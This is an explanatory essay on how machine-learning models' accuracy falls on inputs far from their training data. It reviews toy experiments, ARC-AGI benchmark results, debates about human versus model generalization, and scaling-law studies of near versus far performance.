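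In *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited*, Mutlu (2025, revised 2026) did this for a very simple problem, deciding whether an integer is odd or even. The method, which is not a neural network, writes the integer as 32 binary digits, uses a wavelet transform to split them into coarse and fine patterns, and sorts integers into clusters by the average strength of each pattern. It then uses training examples to find which clusters contain mostly odd numbers. The last binary digit always gives the answer, so the input contains everything needed for a perfect score.

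After training on integers up to 10,000, the method was right for 84.3 percent of held-out integers in that range. Accuracy was 80.0 percent between 10,001 and 20,000, then 71.5 percent up to 50,000, 66.3 percent up to 100,000, and 59.7 percent up to a million. Guessing would give 50 percent. But when Mutlu retrained the method separately on numbers of each binary length, accuracy was between 78 and 88 percent, even for the longest. The large numbers were therefore not much harder in themselves, and most of the fall came from using clusters fitted to small numbers on large ones.

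The errors support the same conclusion. In the furthest range, the method called about 80 percent of even numbers odd but only 0.5 percent of odd numbers even, as if the dividing line between clusters were in the wrong place. On a wider range of integers, increasing the training set from 500 to 80,000 examples raised accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. On the original range, moving the last digit to the other end of the sequence raised accuracy from 83.2 to 98.6 percent, although the input contained the same information.

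Difficulty is harder to rule out in a study of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate mutual information from a sample of data, using about 625,000 synthetic datasets with known answers. For each test dataset, they averaged the distance to its ten nearest neighbours among 50,000 training datasets, using the network's internal representations. Error tended to increase with this distance, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The distance depends on the network's own features but not on the correct answer, so the result is not circular.

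They also tested distribution families missing from the training data. For samples of 300 to 500 points, the network's median squared error was 0.013 on familiar families and 0.16 on unfamiliar ones, about twelve times as large. The network was still much more accurate on the unfamiliar families than KSG, a standard estimator that needs no training, whose median error rose even more, from 0.049 to 2.8. The true values were typically higher in the unfamiliar families, and KSG tends to underestimate high values. So the network's errors on these families cannot be attributed to distance alone.

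When Gritsai and colleagues trained the network only on smaller datasets with fewer variables, it could handle extra variables in familiar families, and unfamiliar families with no more variables than in training. It struggled when the family was unfamiliar and also had extra variables.

Model size mattered more for familiar data. A network with 5.5 million parameters had about half the average error of one with 0.25 million on familiar families, but its error was only 15 percent lower on unfamiliar ones. A middle-sized network did worse than the smallest on both, so the three sizes don't establish a trend.

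### Objects on the wrong background

Photographs are harder to control than numbers, but researchers can cut them up and recombine the parts. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of ImageNet photos, filled the holes to make 1,137 empty scenes, and pasted in other objects. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, grades each combination by how much the new object differs from the original. A hen would be a close match in place of another bird and a distant one in place of a television.

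All 35 pretrained vision models tested, including those trained on both images and text, were 9 to 19 percentage points less accurate on the most distant combinations than on the closest ones. The decline persisted after controls for the size and position of the pasted object.

This axis measures the mismatch between object and background, which is a proxy for distance from the training data. A hen beside a television is probably rare in most photo collections, but Bersch and colleagues did not count how often each combination occurred in the training data. The result also depends on how mismatch is measured. The main measure averages the internal class representations of ten image classifiers. Representations from three independently pretrained networks gave a similar decline, but distances based on text descriptions, image retrieval or a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts gave different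 curves. With the main measure, accuracy rose with mismatch for a minority of backgrounds, and these were more often human environments than natural scenes.

Some of the lost accuracy came from pictures in which the model had recognized the object but still gave the wrong answer. In some of the pictures that one transformer misclassified, many patches still indicated the correct object, but the final output favoured something else. A simple procedure that gave more weight to the evidence from individual patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop it.

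### Copying the closest familiar case

When a model fails on unfamiliar inputs, its errors can suggest what it learned instead of the rule. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One shifts every letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write both the intermediate string and the final one.

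Two operations can be combined into four ordered pairs. Models trained on three of these pairs solved every problem with those three but only 0.01 percent of problems with the fourth. When the missing pair was the same operation twice, the models wrote the correct intermediate string but the wrong final answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models were following the most similar pair from training. In another test, models that had seen the operations in one order had to apply them in the reverse order. Their intermediate strings were always wrong, but their final answers were always right because these two operations give the same result in either order. With a third operation for which order matters, the final answers were all wrong too.

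The drop looks abrupt partly because a single wrong letter counts as complete failure. Zhao and colleagues also measured edit distance, the share of characters that would have to change to correct the output. It rose gradually, from 0 for familiar pairs to 0.13 for a new combination of familiar operations, 0.17 when one of the operations was new, and 0.30 when everything was new.

The tests with new operations are also impossible for any learner, because the training data never show what those operations do and their names don't reveal it. The test with three of the four pairs is fairer, because each operation appears in both positions during training, but three pairs still give little reason to treat the operations as separate parts that can be freely combined. The models learned the missing kind quickly once examples of it made up about 0.015 percent of the data.

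Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and in two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that they fine-tuned on the letter problems. Larger models scored higher on familiar and slightly unfamiliar problems, but failed in similar ways to smaller ones on problems further from their training data.

Video models show a similar tendency to copy. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated videos of moving balls to generate the rest of a video from its first three frames. For a ball moving at constant speed, their best-trained model's average speed error was 0.012 within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. For sizes and speeds outside that range, the model's error was 0.427.

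Increasing the training set from 30,000 to 3 million videos did not reliably reduce the error outside the training range. For a medium-sized model, the error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. Models ranged from 22 million to 310 million parameters, and a further increase to 456 million brought no improvement on the constant-speed task. The models failed to extend the rule that the ball keeps its speed, which is about the simplest in mechanics.

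Other tests by Kang, Yue and colleagues suggest that the models matched new inputs to similar training examples instead. They trained a model on fast balls moving in both directions and then showed it a slow ball. The ball sometimes reversed direction after the first few frames, as would be expected if the model was matching it to a training video of a ball going the other way. A model trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball. When features conflicted, colour had the most influence on which training example the model followed, then size, speed and shape. The examples the model followed were therefore not necessarily the most similar in the features that mattered for physics.

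### Longer inputs

Researchers often test whether a model has learned a general procedure by changing the length of the input, because many procedures work the same way at any length. Transformers trained to add numbers with a fixed number of digits usually add new numbers of that length correctly but fail on longer ones. In the letter experiments of Zhao and colleagues, models trained on four-letter strings made no errors at that length and got nothing right at lengths of two, three, five or six. They tended to add or remove letters so that the output matched the training length.

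A training set in which every string has four letters gives a model no evidence about other lengths. When Zhao and colleagues packed the training text into segments so that models were exposed to a range of lengths, performance on other lengths improved. Their theory of length is circular, though, because it defines the distance between lengths using the model's extra error. The experiments avoid this by counting letters.

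Models do not always fail at new lengths. A model trained with reinforcement learning on chains of at most four steps, discussed earlier, solved chains of up to eleven. Voigt and colleagues cite a theory that may partly explain why some models succeed and others fail. According to this theory, transformers generalize to longer inputs when a procedure that works at every length is simpler for them to represent than a shortcut tied to particular positions.

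Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, trained small transformers to detect whether every number in a sequence was positive. The training sequences had up to 40 numbers, mostly between −3 and 3. The models still did well on much longer sequences if the numbers were similar in size to those in training, but a single very large number could make them fail. Given a sequence containing 70, a model would classify all the numbers as positive even when some were negative.

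They traced this to attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much each item in the input contributes to the result. Attention gives every item a score and uses a function called softmax to convert the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one item out of n has a score at least δ higher than all the others, its weight is at least

1 / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−δ))

With 40 items and a lead of 10, the leading item gets 99.8 percent, which leaves almost nothing for the other 39. Large numbers produced large scores in these models, so the 70 crowded out the negative numbers. The models could classify each number correctly on its own but could not combine the results.

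Replacing softmax with a function that grows more slowly improved performance on unfamiliar inputs, so at least part of this falloff came from the network's design and not from missing data. Naim and colleagues also argue that the failure does not depend on scale, but their evidence is mixed. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters both failed on longer sequences when given only a few examples in the prompt. But the larger model did better on unfamiliar numbers, and so did the smaller one after fine-tuning.

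### Enough variety can remove the fall

The clearest exception comes from experiments on in-context learning, in which a trained model learns a new task from examples in its input, with its parameters unchanged. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses linear functions of ten variables. Each task is a hidden list of ten weights. The model sees up to 50 inputs with their outputs and must predict the output for the last input. The weights form a vector of length 1, so the possible tasks cover the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions, and the angle between two vectors measures the distance between their tasks.

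Goddard and colleagues chose a central arrow and trained each model only on tasks within a certain angle of it. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, models did well inside the training region and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the central arrow, although part of the sphere was still missing from training.

In ten dimensions, the region within 120 degrees contains about 94 percent of the sphere's surface. This high coverage makes the result less surprising but does not explain it, because in three dimensions the same region covers only 75 percent of the surface and the change still happened at about 120 degrees. In both cases the most distant task was 60 degrees from the nearest training task.

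Models that generalized did so because they did not fully exploit their training data. A statistician who knew that all tasks came from the training region would guess only tasks inside it, which is the best strategy for tasks in that region but a bad one for tasks outside it. The broadly trained models behaved more like ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, which makes no assumption about where tasks come from. The narrowly trained models did better than least squares when they had only a few examples. As in the program experiment, specializing improved performance near the training data and worsened it further away.

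The threshold was about the same for networks with two, three and ten layers. Models trained on too few distinct tasks memorized them and failed on new tasks, even within the training region. Noise in the examples moved the threshold to about 135 degrees. Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions in a classification problem and in some nonlinear functions. They also cite studies in which transformers failed on other kinds of change, such as inputs from a new distribution or tasks at right angles to every training task.

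Variety also helped in the video experiments. Kang, Yue and colleagues built scenes by choosing four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 combinations, and held out 10 for testing. As they increased the training set from 6 combinations to 60, the share of test videos that looked physically implausible fell from 67 to 10 percent. Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the amount of data grew along with its variety. The test scenes also became closer to the training scenes. With 60 combinations in training, every test combination differed from at least seven of them by only one object. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this shorter distance and not from learning physics better.

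### What small models can show about large ones

Small experiments can show that a falloff is possible even when data within the training range are plentiful and the correct rule is simple. They can also identify causes, because researchers can change one thing at a time. Researchers testing a commercial model from outside would find it hard to discover the softmax problem, and they could not withhold exactly one pair of operations from the model's training data.

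These experiments are less informative about how often large models receive inputs that are truly distant from their training data. Voigt and colleagues suggest that commercial models score above 90 percent on programming tests because their enormous training sets contain something close to almost every test problem, so what looks like reasoning is often interpolation. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but their experiment did not include a large language model or measure distances in a commercial training set. *World Models* (2026), a survey of video and simulation models, concludes that current video generators capture patterns that correlate with physics but do not enforce physical laws. This fits the results with simulated balls, but the cause may not be the same.

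Training from scratch also excludes knowledge that a large model would have. Nothing in a training set of four-letter strings indicates that a string can have a fifth letter, whereas ordinary text contains words of many lengths. Fine-tuning a large model on a toy problem keeps some of that knowledge, but it also fits the model to the narrow data, so a later failure may reflect the fine-tuning more than the model's earlier abilities.

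The results on scale have a similar limit. Zhao and colleagues varied model size almost 50,000-fold but trained the models on the same few operations. Kang, Yue and colleagues used a hundred times more videos without widening the range of speeds. Larger language models have usually trained on more varied text as well as more text, and greater variety removed the falloff in the experiments of Goddard and colleagues. If scaling up doesn't reduce the falloff in a small experiment, that is therefore good evidence about the effect of adding parameters or more of the same kind of data, but weak evidence about a model whose training data also became more varied.

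## Large models in use: rare facts, unfamiliar tasks and the comparison with people

Large language models therefore need separate tests. Some check whether models do better on questions whose underlying material appears more often in the training text.

### Rare terms, rare facts and unusual wording

Haller and colleagues build on a 2022 result by Razeghi and colleagues, who found that language models solved numerical problems more accurately when the terms in the prompt were more common in the training text. The procedure for multiplying two numbers is the same however common the numbers are, so a model that had fully learned it would not show this pattern. Also in 2022, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered trivia questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. This is less surprising, because a model can't work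 out a minor poet's birthplace from a rule and can only guess if its training data never mentioned it. Supplying relevant documents in the prompt made accuracy depend less on the number of training documents. Many current models can search the web and run code, so they can often get a rare fact or a long multiplication right without having memorized it.

Haller and colleagues studied familiar facts in unfamiliar wording by altering true and false statements with typos, odd word order, translation and similar changes. For each altered set, they trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false. They also asked each model directly whether the statements were true. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because they trained new probes for every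 altered set, a low probe score suggests that truth and falsehood had become harder to separate inside the model, rather than that an old probe had failed on new wording.

Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording. Its scores fell as perplexity rose, whatever the test method. For the simple statements, the standardized slope was −0.64 when the model was asked directly and about −0.45 for the probes. Restricting a set of exam questions to those the model answered correctly did not flatten the slope. Replacing perplexity with counts of short word sequences in OLMo's training corpus did not change the conclusions.

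The results on model size are mixed. With one kind of probe, the steepest slope in the comparison across models was −1.53, for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, and the flattest was −0.07, for Gemma-3 4B. When the models were asked directly, larger Llama models were slightly more robust. The probe result may partly come from the method, since a larger model has more internal signals, which give a probe more ways to fit accidental patterns in the same number of statements.

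Perplexity also failed to reflect some of the drop in scores. Translation barely changed perplexity but lowered scores more than the other alterations did. Scores were not reliably more robust in subjects with more familiar wording. Questions on US history had low perplexity, but scores on them fell sharply, while questions on electrical engineering started with higher perplexity and their scores fell less. Haller and colleagues infer that training on more text about a subject may do little to make a model more robust. That inference seems too strong to me, because the perplexity of an exam question depends on its phrasing as well as on how much the corpus contains about its subject.

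### Games and puzzles built to be unfamiliar

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can count how often something appears in the training data, so test designers instead try to write problems unlike anything in it. The best-known examples are the ARC-AGI tests, which the researcher François Chollet devised. In ARC-AGI-2, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule and has to apply that rule to another grid. In ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, the model has to work out the rules and goal of small two-dimensional games by playing them without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline.

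In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent under the standard test conditions. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the newest results, released on December 4, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent, the best score under standard conditions, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with software that preserves its reasoning between moves (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). On ARC-AGI-2, the winning contest entry scored 91.25 percent, up from 24.03 percent a year earlier.

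In January, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) still described the reasoning of the best models as limited by the knowledge covered in their training. The ARC-AGI-3 results weaken that view, because training cannot teach a model the specific rules of a game it has never seen. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra represented each game as a compact set of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for planning moves.

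A contest entry shows how this can work with fixed parameters. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and uses tools. The agent tries short batches of moves to test a guess about the rules, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training on the test games. The game's distance from the training data matters less once the right rule is in the agent's notes.

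The games test only a narrow kind of novelty. They are deterministic, have definite goals and give feedback after every move, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to learn from experience on a test built around a more complicated board game. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* later found three models that improved substantially over ten playthroughs, by almost as much as people did.

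### Inventing a research method

Research offers less guidance, because nobody can say in advance whether a better method exists. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper, and despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, they achieved 15 percent and 2 percent of the technique's gain, respectively. Two newer models, whose training data covered the technique, did better but did not fully solve the task, so unfamiliarity can't explain the whole shortfall.

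Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested agents on a related task without internet access. The agents had to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, from a baseline of 3,290 towards the human record of 2,600. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones. But Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the other models, so models can differ a lot in skill even when they are recombining known ideas.

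These results are consistent with models being worse at inventing methods than at applying known ones, but inventing methods is also harder, which could explain some of the gap. Published techniques also come from the attempts that succeeded. Many human researchers working on the same problem would not have found the published technique, so a model that falls short of it may still match a typical researcher.

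### Howard's case

Jeremy Howard, who helped develop the training approach behind modern language models, argued in a podcast released in March 2026 that performance falls sharply outside the training data. He said a model can be very good at combining things people have already written, and the number of possible combinations is so large that nobody knows its limits. But in his own research, which often involves things nobody has done before, he sees models switch several times a day from being very clever to failing at basic premises. He attributes this to the models leaving their training distribution.

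One of Howard's examples is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Claude wrote a compiler for the C language in Rust, another programming language, without access to any compiler's source code. Howard considers this a translation of existing compilers into Rust. He reports that Chris Lattner, who created a widely used C compiler, recognized in Claude's version a design choice that Lattner now regards as a mistake and that no other compiler shares. An unusual shared mistake is good evidence of copying, but only for that part of the program.

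Howard also compares language models to curves fitted to points on a graph, which veer off wildly beyond the data. Some curves do this, such as high-degree polynomials, but the networks discussed earlier continued in straight lines or drifted towards a constant. The analogy is therefore a reason to expect errors far from the data, but not a guide to how quickly they should grow. He also suggests that AI solutions to open mathematical problems only combine closely related results, which is harder to maintain since Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

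His daily experience is evidence that models fail on some new work, but he did not measure how far each task was from the training data before seeing the result. How sudden the failure looks may also depend on how one judges success. A program with one wrong assumption can be as useless as one with twenty, and in the letter experiments, the share of fully correct answers collapsed while the share of wrong characters rose gradually.

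### Missing context

A reader who replied to Howard suggested instead that models often fail because they lack information about the project, such as what the user wants, what has already gone wrong and why. Someone who has worked on a problem for months knows much of this and may not notice leaving it out. The model then solves a slightly different problem, and the answer looks stupid. The reader found that Claude nearly matched their own competence when they described the situation in detail, but was poor at gathering that information by itself.

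An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by giving one model familiar and unfamiliar tasks, each with brief and with full context. Suppose that with brief context it solves 80 percent of the familiar tasks and 40 percent of the unfamiliar ones. If full context raises these to 90 and 88 percent, missing information caused most of the gap. If they rise to 90 and 45 percent, Howard's explanation fits better. The context should contain only what a competent newcomer to the project would need. A worked solution would make the task more familiar to the model, so success would fit either explanation.

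Bigio and Sanders of OpenAI explain in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official test software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. The model had to work out each game again at every turn. When they kept the reasoning and summarized old history instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced only a sixth as much text. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

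Later models show similar differences between the standard conditions and software that preserves their reasoning. The table gives the best reported score in each case, in percent.

| Model | Standard conditions | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Within each row the model and the type of game are the same, so distance from the training data cannot account for the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3 percent was a very poor measure of its ability on unfamiliar problems. These results are also evidence that models can gather their own context, at least in games where they can find everything they need by playing. Models working in a company also need some information that exists only in colleagues' memories.

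However, the comparison has no control with familiar tasks. Deleting a model's notes would probably hurt it on a long familiar task too, so the table shows that context matters but not how much of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar work it explains. The table also provides no evidence about research tasks, where a model may keep all its notes and still not have a good idea.

### How much data people need

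People are the usual evidence that a steep falloff is avoidable. In *Large Language Models Are General*, Andrew Ng argues that a typical person sees far less text than the best models but generalizes to a much wider range of tasks. He writes that developers improve models piece by piece, by preparing data for a particular subject or building simulated environments where a model can practise a narrow set of tasks.

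Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* compares how much data people and models learn from. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is 50,000 times as much at 10 trillion and 500,000 times as much at 100 trillion. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data, even counting all 16 years of the teenager's earlier physical experience.

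One objection is that evolution trained the human brain for hundreds of millions of years before birth. Patel answers that the genome, which he puts at 3 gigabytes, is too small to store the result, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution instead found good settings and goals for learning. He adds that evolution can't explain why a model that has finished its general training still needs so many examples for each extra skill, when an educated adult can learn a new programming language without needing a hundred professors to teach it.

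The genome is too small to hold a large store of ready-made knowledge, but a short specification can make learning much more efficient. In the sine experiment, a better choice of inputs was enough for the network to continue the wave accurately. If evolution's long history of trial and error found something comparable for the physical and social world, that would help explain why people need so little data.

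Another objection is that Patel's first figure leaves out what people see, hear and touch. He estimates that including the senses would bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 10 to 100 billion, a model would still have between 100 and 10,000 times as much data as a person. Patel also argues that the missing sensory data can't be essential, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This shows that no single sense is necessary, but a blind person still has touch and hearing. Sign language is also a full language, so his claim that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words is doubtful.

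Patel also rejects larger models as a remedy, calculating that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. Others doubt that current models have reached the limits of their design, because companies have had plenty of text and little reason to use less. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers train language models on about as many words as a child hears, and some entries have roughly matched the grammatical competence of GPT-2, a model from 2019. That is still far below an adult's competence, but academic teams achieved it with small budgets.

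How much data a learner needs is separate from how steeply its performance falls as tasks become less familiar. A person might learn chess from few games and still play badly when someone changes the rules. To compare how steeply performance falls in people and models, we would need to know how far a task is from each learner's experience, and nobody has a record of everything a person has seen.

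### Do people decline more gently?

Other replies to Howard argue that people also do badly outside their experience. This is harder to notice in people because their experience varies, so someone else can often do what one person can't. Inventions provide some support for this view, since several groups sometimes solve a long-standing problem at nearly the same time. That makes sense if the solution combines several ideas and the last has only just become available. On this view, scientists rarely jump far beyond what they know. They take a small step, check it, and then build on the result.

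Simultaneous discovery shows that people depend on nearby ideas, but it doesn't measure how quickly they fail without them. Letter puzzles compare people and models more directly. If abc changes to abd, for example, ijk should change to ijl. Melanie Mitchell and a colleague gave such puzzles to people and to GPT models, then changed the order of the alphabet. People still did well, but the models' performance dropped sharply. Those models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how large the gap is today.

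The writer Gwern Branwen argues that a model's chance of success collapses once a task exceeds a certain length, whereas people who keep working tend to make progress and often finish eventually. Some attribute the difference to memory, because a person keeps learning during the task while a model's parameters stay fixed. Others reply that continued training would not help much if the model still learned little from each example.

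Success rates can fall steeply as tasks get longer because of uncorrected errors, even when every part of the task is close to the training data. If a task has 500 steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, the chance of completing them all without an error is 0.7 percent. If the worker notices every failed step and can retry it once, with the same chance of success, the chance of completing the task rises to 95 percent, although the steps are no more familiar.

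The length of task that models can complete has increased quickly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. A rising horizon doesn't show whether the curve of success against task length has become flatter, because the whole curve could move to longer tasks and keep its shape. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to give people and models the same long tasks, let both continue after failing, and plot success against time. They would also have to count the people who gave up, since timing only those who finished would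 make human performance look too steady.

### When the training data are secret

Outsiders can mistake a familiar task for an unfamiliar one when a developer keeps its training data private. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview, an earlier model, on 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. Without that disclosure, outsiders could have thought this kind of puzzle was wholly new to the model. Keeping test questions private prevents a model from training on them, but a company can still write thousands of similar questions and train on those.

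Release dates have the same limitation. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. The model can't have read guides for that game, but it may have read many for the first *Slay the Spire*.

The problem is worst when comparing successive models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent a few months later. The newer model may be better at everything, its performance may fall less with distance, or its developer may have added training data closer to the benchmark's games. The scores fit all three explanations, and outsiders can't choose between them without knowing what the models were trained on.

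Testing a single model under different conditions avoids part of this difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol improved when OpenAI preserved its reasoning, and the training data were the same in both tests, so they could not have caused the improvement. But this comparison shows only the effect of the conditions. Directly measuring how steeply performance falls with distance from the training data requires a model whose training data are public.

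## Whether larger scale flattens the curve

A larger model usually does better on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but its curve isn't necessarily flatter. Researchers have observed three patterns. When performance near the training data and far from it improves equally, the curve rises but keeps its shape. When far performance improves more, the curve flattens. When near performance improves more, the curve steepens, and in some experiments far performance even gets worse with scale.

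### The answer depends on the units

Suppose that as a model grows, its accuracy rises from 90 to 99 percent on near inputs and from 70 to 96 percent on far ones. The table gives four measures of the gap.

| Measure of the gap | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 20 points | 3 points |
| Far error rate divided by near error rate | 3 | 4 |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.35 | 1.42 |
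| Difference in probits | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 90 percent becomes ln 9, or 2.20. Log-odds and probits both stretch the scale near 100 percent, but here the gap grows slightly when measured in one and shrinks when measured in the other.

The right measure depends on the question. A company that wants to use the model for unfamiliar work cares most about the drop in the far error rate from 30 to 4 percent. An engineer deciding where to put human checkers may care more about the ratio, because a far input is now four times as likely as a near one to cause a mistake.

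Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, trained forecasting models with about a thousand to 100 million parameters on records from fields such as transport, climate and energy. They tested the models on held-out records from the same collection and on records from other benchmarks, using two scores. The negative log-likelihood depends on how much probability the model gave to the values that occurred, and the percentage error is the average error as a percentage of the true value. As the models grew, the gap between the two sets of test records stayed roughly constant in log-likelihood but closed in percentage error. With more training data, log-likelihood improved faster on the held-out records, while percentage error improved faster on the other benchmarks.

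Yao and colleagues suggest that larger models may eventually forecast unfamiliar records as well as familiar ones. Their suggestion relies on extending two fitted lines until they meet. Beyond that point, the lines imply that models would forecast unfamiliar records better than familiar ones, so the trend probably can't continue indefinitely.

### Near and far performance improving in step

The idea that scale raises the whole curve goes back to early work on language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and measured their loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text. The loss on these texts fell in parallel with the loss on the training distribution, with a roughly constant penalty. It depended almost entirely on how well a model predicted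 text from the training distribution, not on how long the model had trained or how many layers it had.

They also found that the losses followed power laws with nearly equal exponents, which is a slightly different result. If two losses fall towards zero with the same exponent, their ratio stays constant and their difference shrinks. If the far loss is always 10 percent higher than the near loss, the gap is 0.5 when the near loss is 5 and 0.3 when it is 3. Over a limited range, the two descriptions are hard to tell apart.

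More data had a similar effect in machine translation. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (*Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, 2022) trained English-to-German models on between 500,000 and 512 million sentence pairs and tested them on web text, news, patents and Wikipedia. The loss fell at similar rates on most of these test sets as the training data grew. While data was the main constraint, the scaling exponent was about a quarter, so halving the loss took about sixteen times as many sentence pairs.

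For thousands of image classifiers, Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy on data far from the training set against accuracy on data close to it, using probit scales on both axes. On many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. Classifiers trained on anything from 1 to 80 percent of a standard photo collection fell on the same line, as did models of different sizes and even simple nearest-neighbour methods. More data of the same kind raised both accuracies together but did not lift a model above the line.

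Moving along a line does not mean that the gap stays constant. Miller and colleagues explain the lines with a simple mathematical model in which each class of input forms a bell-shaped cloud. The slope of the line is

slope = α / γ

where α is the factor by which the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres, and γ is the factor by which it multiplies their spread. In one simulation they set α to 0.7 and γ to 1, so the slope is 0.7. If the line also passes through the point where both accuracies are 50 percent, it gives these values:

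| Near accuracy | Far accuracy | Gap in points | Gap in probits | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 75.8% | 8.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 97.7% | 91.9% | 5.8 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| 99.9% | 98.2% | 1.7 | 0.9 | 13 |

A model that improves along this line closes the gap in percentage points, while its errors become increasingly concentrated on far inputs.

Accuracy near the training data does not always predict accuracy far from it. Miller and colleagues tested tumour detectors on tissue images from a new hospital. Among models that scored 95 percent on images from the hospitals they were trained on, scores on the new images ranged from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent.

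Later work looked for similar regularities in the losses of language models. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a curve of this form links the two losses:

L_far = K · (L_near − E_near)^κ + E_far

E_near and E_far are the lowest losses that models trained on a particular dataset can reach on each kind of text, and K and κ are fitted numbers. If K and κ are both 1, the two losses fall by equal amounts and the gap stays constant. If K is 2 and κ is 1, the far loss falls twice as fast and the gap narrows. But in both cases, when the near loss reaches its minimum, a gap of E_far − E_near remains. Some of that gap may exist because the far text is inherently harder to predict. The rest comes from training on different text, and according to the formula, neither a larger model nor more of the same data removes it.

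In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, to find out what determines this curve. The curve hardly moved when they changed the model's size, input length or training settings, or when they replaced Llama with Mamba, a very different kind of network. Changing the training data moved it substantially. The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training.

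| Training data | Network | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |

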